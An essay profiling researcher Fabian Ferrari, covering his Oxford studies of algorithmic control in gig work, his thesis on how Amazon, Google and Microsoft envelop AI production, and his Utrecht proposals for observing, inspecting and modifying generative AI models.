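# Fabian Ferrari: from platform research at Oxford to AI governance at Utrecht

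## Training and research on platform work at Oxford, to 2022

Fabian Ferrari is Assistant Professor in Cultural AI at Utrecht University. He studies who owns and controls the production of artificial intelligence (AI) and how public bodies can govern it. His best-known articles are about regulating generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He previously studied the gig economy, in which drivers, couriers and freelancers find work through companies such as Uber, Deliveroo and Upwork.

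Ferrari took a BA in social sciences at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf and an MSc in politics and communication at the London School of Economics. In 2018 he began a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council and an Oxford award, the Scatcherd European Scholarship, funded it, according to the institute. *Fabian Ferrari*, his profile page at Green Templeton College, gives his topic as "the invisible human labour in the shadows of artificial intelligence", which is narrower than the topic of the finished thesis. In the acknowledgements of that thesis, *Forces of Neural Production* (2022), Ferrari thanks his supervisor, Mark Graham, and Fenwick McKelvey, who hosted him as a visiting researcher at Concordia University in Montréal in 2021–22. He then went to Utrecht as a postdoctoral researcher on AI governance, according to the Centre for Digital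 Humanities' *New CDH affiliated member*, and later became an assistant professor there.

### Platforms, Fairwork and Geonet

Graham is Professor of Internet Geography at Oxford and studies how digital connections affect the world's economic margins, according to his profile at the Global Solutions Initiative. He also directs Fairwork, where Ferrari was a researcher during his doctorate. Fairwork is an action-research project, meaning that its members try to improve the pay and conditions they study, largely by scoring companies and publishing the scores. Ferrari co-wrote a report that rated 17 platforms for remote gig work and found that much of the industry failed to offer basic standards of fairness. He also co-wrote one on the companies' responses to COVID-19. Ferrari's Oxford publications also draw on Geonet, a project at the same institute funded by the European Research Council.

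A digital labour platform is a company's online system that matches workers with customers and manages the work by algorithm. Some platform work, such as delivering meals, has to be done in a particular place. Graham and his colleagues use the term "cloud work" for jobs that a client can order from any country and a worker can do in any other. Both kinds rely on algorithmic management, which *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time* (2026) defines as software doing what human supervisors used to do, including assigning tasks, monitoring performance and applying rewards or penalties. A literature review, *Algorithmic management in the global gig economy* (2026), cites a 2023 estimate that online on-demand work could account for up to 12% of the global labour force.

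Ferrari came to this field with the questions of political economy: who owns a system, who pays for it, who profits, and what power this gives them. On a platform, much of that power is algorithmic. The company directs what people do through software rules, rankings and automated decisions, often without a manager speaking to a worker. Ferrari's main article from these years is about how complete that power is.

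### "Fissures in Algorithmic Power"

In *Fissures in Algorithmic Power* (2021), published in *Cultural Studies*, Ferrari and Graham use platform work to argue that both enthusiasts and critics of algorithms were wrong to credit them with an almost hegemonic power over society. Enthusiasts had written that algorithms would bring efficiency and good governance, while critics had documented racial bias in search engines and the damage that automated decisions do to working-class communities. A Portuguese version, *Fissuras no Poder Algorítmico*, followed the same year.

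Ferrari and Graham call a platform's power a "double articulation" because it works through both what the software does (the material side) and how the company describes the work (the discursive side). They then turn to the cracks in that power.

On the material side, the software assigns jobs, sets prices and tracks performance, and workers can rarely see how. Companies also change it constantly and test variants on people without their knowledge. Ferrari and Graham cite an example from a paper for the International Labour Organization, in which a company like Uber can send most drivers along the best route and a few along a worse, little-tested one to collect data on the road. The drivers are not told about this or paid for it.

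The discursive side concerns vocabulary. Deliveroo, the food-delivery company, gave its managers a list of approved phrases, under which a courier has a "supplier agreement" and never an "employment contract". The wording has legal consequences, since a self-employed contractor in Britain gets no sick pay, holiday pay or minimum wage. Vocabulary also determines what counts as work. Couriers waiting outside restaurants help the company absorb a sudden rush of orders, but it classes the wait as non-work time and pays nothing for it. Wood, Graham and colleagues had found in 2019 that online freelancers spend an average of 16 hours a week looking for jobs. A representative of a large transport platform said in an interview that "we don't pay our workers", meaning that customers pay the workers, who then pay the platform a fee.

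Ferrari and Graham think platforms differ from older workplaces with electronic surveillance in using algorithms both to control workers and to deflect blame. Each use reinforces the other. When a company withholds wages, for example, it can blame a glitch. They do not think resistance to such surveillance is new, and they cite research on call centres from 2000. *Artificial intelligence at work* (2022), whose author did fieldwork in a call centre, makes the same comparison and argues that the surveillance has changed, but that this does not mean algorithms now dominate workers.

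Ferrari and Graham define "fissures" as "moments in which algorithms do not govern as intended". They sort these moments by how workers relate to the platform's rules. Workers can break the rules (manipulation), follow them in ways the designers did not foresee (subversion), or organise to have them rewritten (disruption). The categories overlap, and each carries a risk.

Manipulation includes the use of unauthorised apps, false location data and rented accounts. Drivers often use these to choose among requests or to refuse bad ones without a penalty, and they do not necessarily earn more by doing so. Companies can close the accounts of drivers they catch, and some drivers face legal consequences. Manipulation can also erode trust within the networks that precarious workers depend on, because companies encourage drivers to report each other and some of the people working on rented accounts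 are migrants without a work permit.

Subversion stays within the rules. Drivers at an airport in Washington coordinated their availability so that the app registered a shortage and raised fares. Upwork's software takes periodic pictures of freelancers' screens, and some freelancers learned the timing and planned their breaks around it. Couriers in Berlin discussed in chat groups how the app distributes orders. Subversion carries a less obvious risk, which is that people who study a scoring system closely enough to profit from it may come to treat the scoring as normal. One courier told a workshop that he rode very fast to reach his performance targets and sometimes ran red lights.

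Disruption is open and collective, and its risks are that the organisation falls apart or that the company breaks it. Ferrari and Graham's most instructive case is the dispute at Deliveroo in London in August 2016, when the company decided to switch riders' pay to a fee for each delivery. The riders were formally separate suppliers with no common workplace, but Deliveroo's algorithm had set meeting points near popular restaurants to make deliveries more efficient. Riders waiting there for orders got to know each other, talked about conditions and organised against the new pay scheme. A labour organiser told the researchers that the meeting points had helped workers to "build a collective identity".

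The case fits the double articulation well, since Deliveroo described its riders as independent businesses while its software brought them together on the same pavement. It fits the definition of a fissure less well, because the algorithm did send riders where the company wanted them. The company failed to control their conversations once they arrived. Ferrari and Graham say in a footnote that they want a broad definition, and it has to be very broad to cover both a pay protest and a falsified location signal.

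Ferrari and Graham give no outcome for the London dispute. They write that platform workers' collective action in general has had limited material success, and that protests form quickly, often without a union, and collapse quickly, partly because so many workers leave the job. Workers are not always united, either. Food-delivery workers in South Africa described strikers vandalising the bikes of colleagues who kept working. Ferrari and Graham see more leverage in the companies' sensitivity to public opinion. They quote Uber's 2019 stock-market filing, in which the company admitted that the #DeleteUber campaign of 2017 had led hundreds of thousands of consumers to leave within days. However, this was a consumer boycott, so it is weak evidence of drivers' strength.

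### How strong the evidence is

Ferrari and Graham draw on a decade of interviews, surveys, focus groups and workshops in Europe, Africa and Asia. The workshops brought workers and managers together, and some workers said that in years on the job they had never before seen anyone from the company. Ferrari and Graham give no totals, and say they aim to show that the practices exist, not how common they are. That is enough for their main thesis, since a few well-documented cases can refute the idea that algorithmic control is total, but it does not establish how far workers shift the balance of power.

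Ferrari and Graham take other people's surveys as a sign that manipulation is more than marginal. The first is by the communication scholar Julie Chen, who found in 2018 that about 40% of drivers surveyed in China had either installed bot apps that sort or accept requests automatically (1,719 drivers) or registered their vehicles on several devices (505). Ferrari and Graham call the respondents ride-hailing drivers, but the title of Chen's article refers to taxi drivers, so the figure may not apply to the typical Uber or Didi driver.

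The other survey, by an economic research institute in Jakarta, covered 516 platform workers. It reportedly found that 81% of motorcycle and ride-hailing drivers had manipulated orders to reach their targets, while 61% knew of colleagues who did so to get incentives. These numbers are surprising, because one would expect more drivers to know of a cheating colleague than to admit to cheating. Ferrari and Graham took them from a *Straits Times* story about what fake bookings cost the platforms. They suggest that the practice was widespread in Jakarta, but the exact percentages are too doubtful to rely on.

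Later studies support the general picture and complicate it. Qadri and D'Ignazio, as summarised in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), found that drivers on Jakarta's mobility platforms develop their own "ways of seeing" the city's transport market. These can complement the platform's algorithms as well as contest them, so a worker's workaround may help the company run its service.

Ferrari and Graham describe a cat-and-mouse game between workers and platforms, without a clear winner. Williams and Rani, in *Resilience through resistance* (2026), give reason to doubt that the two sides are so evenly matched. Platforms that detect resistance through their fraud-detection systems can add penalties and tighten the algorithms, which leaves workers under closer control than before. Williams and Rani rely on case studies of domestic and beauty workers in India, and note that there is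 still little research on how platforms respond to resistance.

The sharpest published criticism is of a similar argument, made by the media scholars Tiziano Bonini and Emiliano Treré in *Algorithms of Resistance*. The book, as *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* recounts, follows similar tactics from gig workers to artists and political activists. The reviewer Lee warned that Bonini and Treré risked romanticising everyday resistance, and they partly accepted the point in their *Response to Reviewers* (2024). The criticism applies less to Ferrari and Graham, who attach a risk to every practice and state that fissures do not amount to worker power. Lee also suggested that the real adversary may be the company behind the algorithm, and Bonini and Treré replied that this was what they had meant by platform power. Ferrari's own work was also moving towards the companies.

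### *Digital Work in the Planetary Market*

In May 2022 MIT Press published *Digital Work in the Planetary Market*, a collection that Graham and Ferrari edited. Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for open access. The book has 18 chapters and an introduction by the editors. The introduction also appeared in Russian in 2025 as *Введение к книге «Цифровая работа на планетарном рынке»*.

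The introduction opens in a rural town in Uganda, a day's journey from the nearest international airport. In 2012 a foreign company installed computers in shipping containers there and hired local people to label images and video for clients in the Americas, Europe and Asia. The labels were used for machine-learning systems, programs that learn patterns from labelled examples. By 2017, when one of the editors visited, the business had moved into a large office where 300 people worked in shifts. Most were tracing the outlines of cars, roads, buildings and birds in photographs of North American suburbs. They could describe the task accurately but didn't know what it was for, because nobody had told them.

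Work like this seems as if it could happen anywhere, but the people willing and able to do it live in particular places. Graham and Ferrari use this tension to argue against both the 1990s vision of a cyberspace outside the physical world and the journalist Thomas Friedman's "flat" world of 2005, in which anyone can compete from any place. They argue that both views wrongly took instant communication to mean that distance no longer mattered. They prefer the word "planetary" to "global" because "global" tends to suggest a space that is everywhere and nowhere. Even digital data passes through physical cables and is stored on servers in some country's jurisdiction.

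In Graham and Ferrari's account, the planetary market depends first on widespread internet access. By early 2021 more than five billion people, nearly two-thirds of humanity, were online, so a firm could in principle send information work to almost any region. Standard file formats, rating systems and payment services then turn the work into a commodity that buyers can search for and compare. People seeking these jobs outnumber the jobs available, so they bid against each other across borders. Unlike most workers, firms can move to wherever labour is cheapest. Graham and Ferrari call the result a race to the bottom. Their introduction gives no wage data for this claim and refers instead to earlier work by Graham and Amir Anwar.

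Place still matters throughout the chapters. Hannah Johnston shows that Venezuelans could find online work fairly easily during the country's economic crisis, but that US sanctions disrupted the payment systems that would have paid them. James Steinhoff finds that data scientists are spread around the world, while the powerful firms they work for are concentrated in the United States and China. Graham and Ferrari use the term "conjunctural geography" for such situations, in which people and companies are embedded in a local setting and detached from it at the same time, and the better-placed among them can exploit this.

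Workers can also use the same connections. JS Tan and Moira Weigel write about 996.ICU, a campaign that Chinese programmers began in 2019 against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Through it they found allies among programmers in the United States. Among the other contributors, Janine Berg argues that labour law tied to national territory no longer fits the work, and proposes an international system of governance. Christina Colclough wants trade unions to negotiate over the data that employers collect on their staff.

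The chapter most relevant to Ferrari's next work is by Nick Srnicek, a theorist of platform capitalism. Srnicek argues that computing power and labour, as well as data, are sources of monopoly in AI. He is responding to the common view that a few American and Chinese companies dominate AI because they hold the most data. Ferrari's doctoral thesis, submitted the same year, deals with three of the companies that own the computing power.

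## The 2022 thesis on who controls AI production

In *Forces of Neural Production*, Ferrari asks what forces "enact, and are enacted by, AI's geographies of production". Put more simply, the thesis is about who shapes the way companies make AI across borders, and how this affects governments and culture.

The opening case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts interpret drone and satellite images. In March 2018, news reports revealed that Google was working on it. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and Google later gave up the contract. A spokesperson had said the company was only providing open-source software, but leaked emails showed that its business side expected the revenue to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year. Google had also hired an outsourcing firm to label the images, and the firm's workers did not know they were working for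 Google or the military.

These workers were in much the same position as the Ugandan labellers in *Digital Work in the Planetary Market*, and Ferrari first meant to study people like them. He had arranged several months of fieldwork in Bangalore, starting in April 2020, on the division of labour between data labellers and the engineers who design AI systems. The pandemic ended that plan, and he turned to the US Defense Department's reliance on Google in Maven for a service that, despite its wealth, it could not develop alone. However, the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers after Google left, so the case is better evidence of dependence on a small group of companies than on any one of them.

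### From global to neural production networks

Ferrari's framework adapts global production network theory from economic geography. A global production network is the firms and operations, usually in several countries, that together make, distribute and sell a product. One company, the lead firm, coordinates the network and sets terms for the others. In clothing, the lead firm is typically a brand such as Nike, which handles design and marketing and leaves the sewing to contractors, while in the car industry it is a manufacturer such as Toyota, which controls its suppliers and dealers. Geographers who study these networks ask who captures the value, how the activity is rooted in particular places and relationships, and how some firms gain power over others.

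Ferrari defines a neural production network as a way of organising production that runs on artificial neural networks and is "geographically dispersed but computationally enveloped". An artificial neural network is a program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Production is "enveloped" because people who build something with a neural network have to do so inside a computing system, which usually belongs to someone else. While a clothing brand gains power by spreading production across territory in search of the lowest wages, a company like Amazon gains it by owning the chips, data centres and software that other people use for production.

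The change of focus also affects regulation and culture. In an ordinary production network, regulators struggle because production extends beyond their jurisdiction, and consumers lose sight of the workers because the goods come from far away. In a neural production network, Ferrari expects regulators to devise new instruments against a few very large companies, and people to rent services where they used to buy goods.

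Ferrari does not think that one kind of network replaces the other, and his own material shows that they overlap. About 75% of Amazon's international sales went through its companies in Luxembourg, where it used losses from other countries to lower its taxes. The older theory describes this practice of playing one territory off against another. In 2017 the European Commission ordered Amazon to pay €250 million in back taxes to Luxembourg, but the EU's General Court overturned the decision in 2021.

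The definition has a more serious problem. Ferrari is right that a neural production network cannot exist without computation, while a global production network in principle can, but that computation need not come from three American companies. A university can train a small neural network on its own machines. Ferrari accepts that envelopment results from what companies do and is not inevitable, so the argument depends on his evidence about those companies.

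He later published the framework as an article, *Neural production networks*, in *Environment and Planning F* in December 2023, according to Utrecht University.

### Method

Ferrari chose what methodologists call "paradigmatic" cases, examples that make a wider phenomenon easier to understand when set beside it. A well-known one is the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Michel Foucault used it to explain modern discipline, although nobody had built the prison to Bentham's plan. Ferrari has a case for each part of the argument: Amazon, Google and Microsoft for lead firms, the EU's Digital Single Market Strategy for state action, and the game-engine companies Unity Technologies and Epic Games for culture.

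Ferrari worked mainly from public documents, including technical papers, marketing material, draft laws, speeches and news articles, most of them from 2012 to 2022. He also watched online industry events, spoke informally with experts, and trained an image-generating model at a workshop in Montréal. He held no formal interviews because he doubted he could build enough trust with experts over a video call.

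Documents like these are good evidence of how a company's services fit together and what it wants customers to do, but poor evidence of what happens to the customers. They don't show how many feel trapped or how hard it would be for them to leave. Ferrari is open about the bias in the sources, since marketing exaggerates and companies review their researchers' papers before publication. He says less about the selection of cases. He picked the three firms because they were dominant, so they can show how dominant firms operate but not how far the dominance reaches. He would have needed to compare them with customers or smaller cloud companies to show that.

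### Envelopment: Amazon, Google and Microsoft

The main argument about the three companies is that they decentralise the production of AI and centralise its provision. They want as many people as possible to build AI systems, as long as those people use the companies' tools and machines.

Ferrari's most detailed example is Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot, an "AutoML" service that automates much of the work of building a machine-learning model. Normally a specialist has to prepare the data, choose an algorithm and adjust many settings. With Autopilot, the customer supplies a data set, and the service tries many combinations of algorithms and settings and ranks the resulting models for the customer to choose from. A marketing agency with no AI experts could use it to make predictions from its social media data.

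In this sense, production has spread to the agency. However, Autopilot is a feature of SageMaker, a platform within Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division. The agency stores its data and trains the model there, and pays Amazon again whenever it runs the model. Ferrari says the agency could not combine Amazon's tool with storage from Google or Microsoft. That is too strong, since customers can copy data from one cloud to another, but copying costs money and the staff would have to learn a new system.

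There is better evidence that at least one of the companies wanted this effect. A US congressional investigation in 2020 published an internal Google document about cloud pricing. It includes a discussion of a discount for customers who took a whole set of data services, because "it will be much harder for them to migrate away from us".

Free software can serve the same end. Google gives away TensorFlow, a set of tools for building neural networks, and outside programmers find and fix its faults. Students learn to use it at university and arrive at Google already trained. TensorFlow also leads users towards Google's paid computing. Ferrari presents this control as partial, as he and Graham did with platforms. In 2018, for example, people used FakeApp, a program built on TensorFlow, to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, a use Google had not intended.

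The companies also supply their own AI laboratories. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, made an operating loss of £477 million, and Google waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, on 128 of Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs. An outside customer would have paid about $688,000 a week for that many. Ferrari sees this as a subsidy in computing as well as money, though Google has not published what it charges DeepMind.

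According to figures in the thesis from the research firm Gartner, Amazon had 40.8% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2020, Microsoft 19.7%, Alibaba 9.5%, Google 6.1% and Huawei 4.2%. These figures are now out of date, and they covered website hosting and ordinary storage as well as AI. Alibaba had a larger share than Google, but Ferrari left out the two Chinese companies because he could find few English-language documents about them.

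### Sovereignty: the four roles of the state

Ferrari's second force is governments' attempt to regain control, which European politicians call digital sovereignty. He takes four roles of the state from the geographer Rory Horner. As a facilitator, a state attracts and supports business, as Ireland does with its low corporate tax. As a regulator, it restricts what business may do. As a producer, it owns companies, and as a buyer, it purchases from businesses. Horner noted that a state can hold several roles at once, and Ferrari argues that in AI these roles interfere with each other.

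The first conflict is between the facilitator and the regulator. The EU wants to increase investment in AI and limit the power of the largest technology companies. Nearly everyone who develops AI needs computing power, so Ferrari expects part of any new investment to go to the dominant cloud providers. This would strengthen the companies the EU is trying to restrain.

The reasoning is plausible, but the thesis does not establish how large the effect is. About half of the EU's AI investment in 2019 went to staffing, and Ferrari says he cannot tell how much of the total reached the lead firms.

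The main regulation Ferrari discusses is the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places obligations on very large "gatekeeper" companies. It sets rules in advance, whereas competition authorities normally have to show that a company has already behaved badly. Ferrari expected Amazon, Google and Microsoft all to qualify as gatekeepers, and noted that the law covers cloud computing. In September 2023 the European Commission named all three, but for services such as Google's search engine, Microsoft's Windows and Amazon's marketplace. It did not include their cloud services, which matter most to his argument.

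The second conflict is between the producer and the buyer. The EU and its members own little computing infrastructure, so they have to buy it, and their spending helps the suppliers grow. The German state, for instance, held 31.9% of Deutsche Telekom, which had an estimated 2% of the European cloud market in 2020. Similarly, Britain's tax authority spent £11 million on Amazon's cloud in 2018, six times what it received from Amazon Web Services in corporation tax.

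Ferrari's main example is GAIA-X, a project that the German and French economics ministries started in 2019 to make Europe less dependent on foreign clouds. It soon chose to connect existing providers through common software rather than build its own cloud. Amazon and Microsoft criticised the plan and then joined it, while Alibaba and Huawei sponsored its 2021 summit. One French member complained that the companies on the board were all clients or partners of the American cloud giants.

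Ferrari attributes the retreat to corporate lobbying. He mentions bureaucracy and infighting as other possible causes but does not weigh them against lobbying. His evidence shows that the foreign companies took part in the discussions, but not that they changed the design.

Ferrari also distinguishes producers of AI from providers. A ministry that trains a model on Amazon's servers is producing AI, but it depends on Amazon because it buys computing from the company. To escape that dependence, it would have to become a provider by owning the computing infrastructure. He thinks state ownership would not automatically solve the problem, because a state can also keep exclusive control of what it owns.

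Buyers may have a little more choice of supplier than this account suggests. Ferrari describes how Microsoft beat Amazon to a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2019. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 and a year later split the replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A large customer can therefore avoid relying on a single supplier, although three of the four winners were the companies in the thesis.

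Ferrari set out to explain both how states shape AI production and how AI production shapes states. He concedes that he could answer only the second question, because the new EU laws were not yet in force. *State roles in platform governance*, an article published online in 2023, includes the analysis of the four roles. Utrecht University lists it in the April 2024 print issue of *Competition and Change*.

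### Hyperproduction: media from game engines

"Hyperproduction" is Ferrari's term for the spread of deep generative models through cultural life. These neural networks learn from a collection of images, text or sound and produce new examples of the same kind. The chapter expands an article he wrote with Fenwick McKelvey, which the journal *Distinktion* later published.

The companies in this part of the thesis are much smaller than Google. Unity and Epic make game engines, the software that draws a video game's three-dimensional scenes and simulates its physics. Both rent their engines to other industries. Carmakers use them to simulate situations that a driverless car will rarely meet on the road, such as a unicyclist in a pink bodysuit, so that the car's software can learn from them and apply what it learns in real driving.

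It works the other way round for virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts. Maya, who advertised Puma in Southeast Asia, began with software that analysed millions of real faces from Instagram and other sites.

Ferrari describes both as cases of rentier capitalism, in which companies make money by owning an asset and charging for access to it. Epic's MetaHuman Creator, for instance, lets people design realistic digital humans for free, but the licence restricts their use to Epic's own engine. The chapter also shows that the three companies are not all-powerful. Google's DeepMind laboratory had to rent from a smaller firm, Unity, when it signed a deal to train its algorithms in Unity's simulations.

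This is the weakest of the three parts. A game engine draws a scene according to instructions, while a generative model produces an image from patterns it has learned, and much of the evidence concerns game engines. Tesla, for example, trained its cars on 371 million simulated images, and said it made most of this data with procedural algorithms. Tesla had not said whose engine it used, and Ferrari points to a job advertisement that asked for experience with Epic's. The image generators that became popular from 2022 did not need a game engine. They used models trained on existing pictures to produce images from typed descriptions. Ferrari's opening example, the Russian image generator ruDALL-E, worked this way.

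### How the three forces conflict

In the conclusion, Ferrari discusses how the three forces interact. He uses DALL-E mini, a free image generator that spread across Twitter in June 2022, to illustrate the relation between hyperproduction and envelopment. Independent developers made it with chips that Google lent them to train and run it, so the joke images that seemed a triumph of amateur creativity also advertised Google's hardware. Ferrari expected this alliance between the owners of computing and the owners of media-making tools to become a struggle as they competed for the same income.

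Hyperproduction also causes problems for sovereignty. European debate about synthetic media focused mostly on deep fakes and misinformation, and Ferrari thought this drew attention away from the companies supplying the tools. The draft AI Act required users to label such content, while China's 2022 draft rules placed duties on the providers of what they called deep synthesis services. He cites the Chinese rules as an example of oversight, though not democratic oversight.

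As long as a handful of companies own the means to run advanced neural networks, governments have limited leverage over them. This problem is more basic than the choice between sovereignty and envelopment. The word "sovereignty" does not help much, because anyone can use it. When Microsoft, which sells cloud services, objected to GAIA-X, a spokesperson argued that sovereignty in the cloud age needed "the most powerful cloud solution".

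### The three-firm picture after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after Ferrari finished the thesis. The boom that followed severely tested his choice of lead firms.

Nvidia is the most obvious omission. Ferrari paid close attention to the AI chips that Google and Amazon had designed for themselves and treated them as a scarce asset. But most AI developers were training their models on Nvidia's graphics processors, which the large cloud companies also had to buy. Nvidia has its own form of lock-in too, since programmers write for its chips with its CUDA software and have to rework their code to move to a rival's. Envelopment describes this well, but here the three cloud companies are partly enveloped themselves. Nvidia is also a lead firm of the older kind, because it leaves the manufacturing to contractors, above all TSMC in Taiwan, and its production network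 depends heavily on that one island.

OpenAI appears in the thesis as a research partner of Microsoft, which had invested a billion dollars in it and built it a supercomputer. But Ferrari asked what would happen if OpenAI began licensing its image generator to clients, and he noted that it was already selling access to its language model GPT-3, a business he thought was at an early stage. Selling access to models has since made OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic into large companies with their own customers. Both act as lead firms by setting prices and conditions for the developers who build on their models.

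AI developers such as Anthropic still depend on the cloud companies. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. But the cloud companies now depend on the developers too, because a cloud company without the most popular models risks losing customers to one that has them. Ferrari's framework can accommodate this mutual dependence, since he had already found Google renting from Unity, but his diagrams cannot, because they show three separate ecosystems, each with one company at the top.

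Chinese open-weight models are harder to fit into this thesis. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' trained weights, which others can download and run on suitable machines. Users can move such a model from one cloud provider to another, which they cannot do with a model kept on its owner's servers. This weakens the kind of lock-in that Ferrari described with Autopilot. It does less to reduce the need for hardware, because the largest of these models still require more computing power than most organisations own.

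Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and sells the cloud computing to run them, so it helps others produce AI and gains from providing the infrastructure, much as Google did with TensorFlow. Alibaba would have made a good fourth case, and it was already third in the world in Gartner's table.

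## Regulating generative AI: work at Utrecht, 2022–2024

At Utrecht, Ferrari shifted from studying the companies that own computing power to studying the models that run on it and how governments could regulate them.

The media scholar José van Dijck led the project that supported Ferrari's post from 2022 to 2024, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities. The money came from the Spinoza Prize, the highest scientific award in the Netherlands, which van Dijck had won for research on how digital media affect social life. The prize was worth €2.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch scientist receives top award for work on digital media's effect*.

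Van Dijck brought a view of digital industries as layered systems. In 2021 she had compared them to a tree, in which the apps people see depend on a trunk of platforms and roots of cables, data centres and other infrastructure. Their co-author Antal van den Bosch, a computational linguist, brought technical knowledge of language models.

### Open models and public models

In *Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge*, a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch (2023) discussed what happens to knowledge when private companies own the models that help produce it. Developers build many applications on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. OpenAI and Google had named some of the data behind GPT-4 and PaLM, their main models at the time, but had not disclosed its exact composition or sources. Scientists therefore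 could not properly inspect, replicate or test the models.

The three wanted foundation models to become both open and public. AlgoSoc, a research programme in which van Dijck is a principal investigator, explains the difference in its summary of the commentary (2023). A model is open if outsiders can inspect it in detail and replicate it, and public if society treats it as a utility that everyone can use. A published model that runs only on very expensive hardware may be open, but it is hardly public. A chatbot with secret training data is not open, even if a government makes it public by giving every citizen free use of it.

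This definition of "open" is strict. Many companies that publish their models' weights keep the training data secret, so outsiders can run and study the models but not replicate them. The meaning of "public" is less clear, because a utility can belong to the state or to a regulated private company, and these arrangements distribute power differently.

The three were more specific when they briefed the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, which was working with other ministries on a national vision for generative AI. Utrecht University's *UU researchers advise government on regulation of ChatGPT and other generative AI* gives their main points. EU lawmakers had not yet specified which technical details companies must disclose, or to whom, so the three wanted precise definitions, and access for independent researchers to clearly defined layers of information. They also warned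 that regulation was not enough while a handful of American and Chinese firms dominated the field. They wanted governments to invest in open and public alternatives, such as the open-source language model BLOOM, and to keep supporting them, because such projects cannot match the large companies' computing power. In the terms of Ferrari's thesis, the state would be a producer as well as a regulator. He returned to this idea in his later work on public computing.

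### Why "transparency" is too vague

In *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023), Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch proposed three conditions for governing generative AI: people must be able to observe, inspect and modify it. Ferrari developed these conditions further in *The Governance of Generative AI* (2025), a chapter he wrote alone for a book that van Dijck co-edited.

In the chapter, Ferrari objects to "AI transparency" as a goal because the word does not specify which information a company must disclose, in what format, or to whom, so a company can claim to be transparent and still give a regulator little useful information. Developers often publish model cards, which describe a model's data, biases and ethical issues, but researchers and US senators had criticised the cards from OpenAI and Meta for leaving out too much. Transparency also suggests a fixed state, while developers keep changing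 their models. Ferrari prefers "observability", a term he takes from Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann, because it draws attention to what people need to keep watching a system over time.

Regulators first have to agree on what a rule applies to, which the legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher calls a "regulatory object". Ferrari compares generative AI with genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Javier Lezaun had studied how authorities trace GMOs from the farm to the table, and found that they need an unambiguous label for each organism in their databases and standard tests to detect it. Without both, an inspector could not tell a modified seed from an ordinary one.

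Regulating generative AI could mean regulating the chatbot, the model behind it or the data centre that runs the model. Ferrari thinks regulators should observe all three and how they depend on each other, but he concentrates on the model, which is the trunk in van Dijck's tree metaphor.

The comparison works better for labels than for detection. A modified seed always carries its altered gene, but AI-written text has no reliable trace unless the provider adds one. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

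Ferrari accepted that such watermarks could help democratic oversight, but noted that China's rules on them also served censorship. He worried that in Europe, companies like OpenAI and Google would decide how watermarking works. Some evidence supports this concern. Gao Ya (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI uses two marking systems. One of them is SynthID, which Google developed.

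### The five layers of a model

Ferrari wants regulators to decide which parts of a model particular people can examine, and for what purpose, rather than make every model completely open. Stanford University took its open model Alpaca offline over safety concerns, and he accepts that a closed model with good safeguards may be better than an open one without them. To help regulators make these decisions, he and his co-authors divided a foundation model into five layers.

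| Layer | What an inspector would examine | Who could change it | Ferrari's reason for changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images or video that the model first learned from | The developer, during the first training | Less bias and harmful output; data protection |
| Fine-tuning data | The smaller set of examples, such as dialogues, that adapts the model to a task | The organisation that adapts the model | Control over how the model behaves after the first training; data protection |
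| Architecture | A configuration file that describes the structure of the neural network | The developer, or users of a model they can train | Lower size, training time and energy use |
| Trained weights | The file of numbers that the model learned | The developer, or users who train a model from scratch | None |
| Scripts | The computer code for training the model and producing output | The developer, or users who train a model from scratch | Control over replication, retraining and output |

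Most public debate is about training data, because of copyright and privacy. Ferrari writes that GPT-3.5 learned from 45 terabytes of text, or about 300 billion words. But 45 terabytes was the size of the raw web data OpenAI collected for the earlier GPT-3, before filtering out most of it. The error lends some support to his complaint about how little companies disclose.

Fine-tuning data help an inspector see which kinds of toxic or unsuitable output a company has trained its model to avoid, but companies usually keep these data secret. Google was more open about architecture in 2017, when its researchers published the transformer design, which OpenAI then used for its own models.

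The layers make vague demands for openness more precise and show how little a regulator can change directly. Ferrari says regulators should be able to modify fine-tuning data, but for the other layers they would have to order a developer to act. Intervening after a model's release is also difficult, because a developer who has to remove unlawful material from the original training data may need to train the model again, at great expense.

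### Changing trained weights

Ferrari sees no reason to modify trained weights. He argues that they are simply the end result of training, and that changing them manually would probably harm the model's performance. He is right if he means editing individual numbers by hand, because a large model has billions of them and people can rarely tell what any one of them does.

It is wrong as a general claim and conflicts with what he writes about fine-tuning. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters. The weights are parameters, so anyone who alters the fine-tuning data for the reasons Ferrari gives does so to change the weights.

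Developers can also change weights more directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published a method for editing a single fact in a language model. They located the part of the network that seemed to store the fact and calculated a small change to its weights. After one such edit, the model answered as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. These edits often fail to carry over to related facts, and many of them together can damage the model, which partly supports Ferrari's concern about performance. But a regulator might have good reason to want such a method, such as removing someone's personal data from a model without retraining it.

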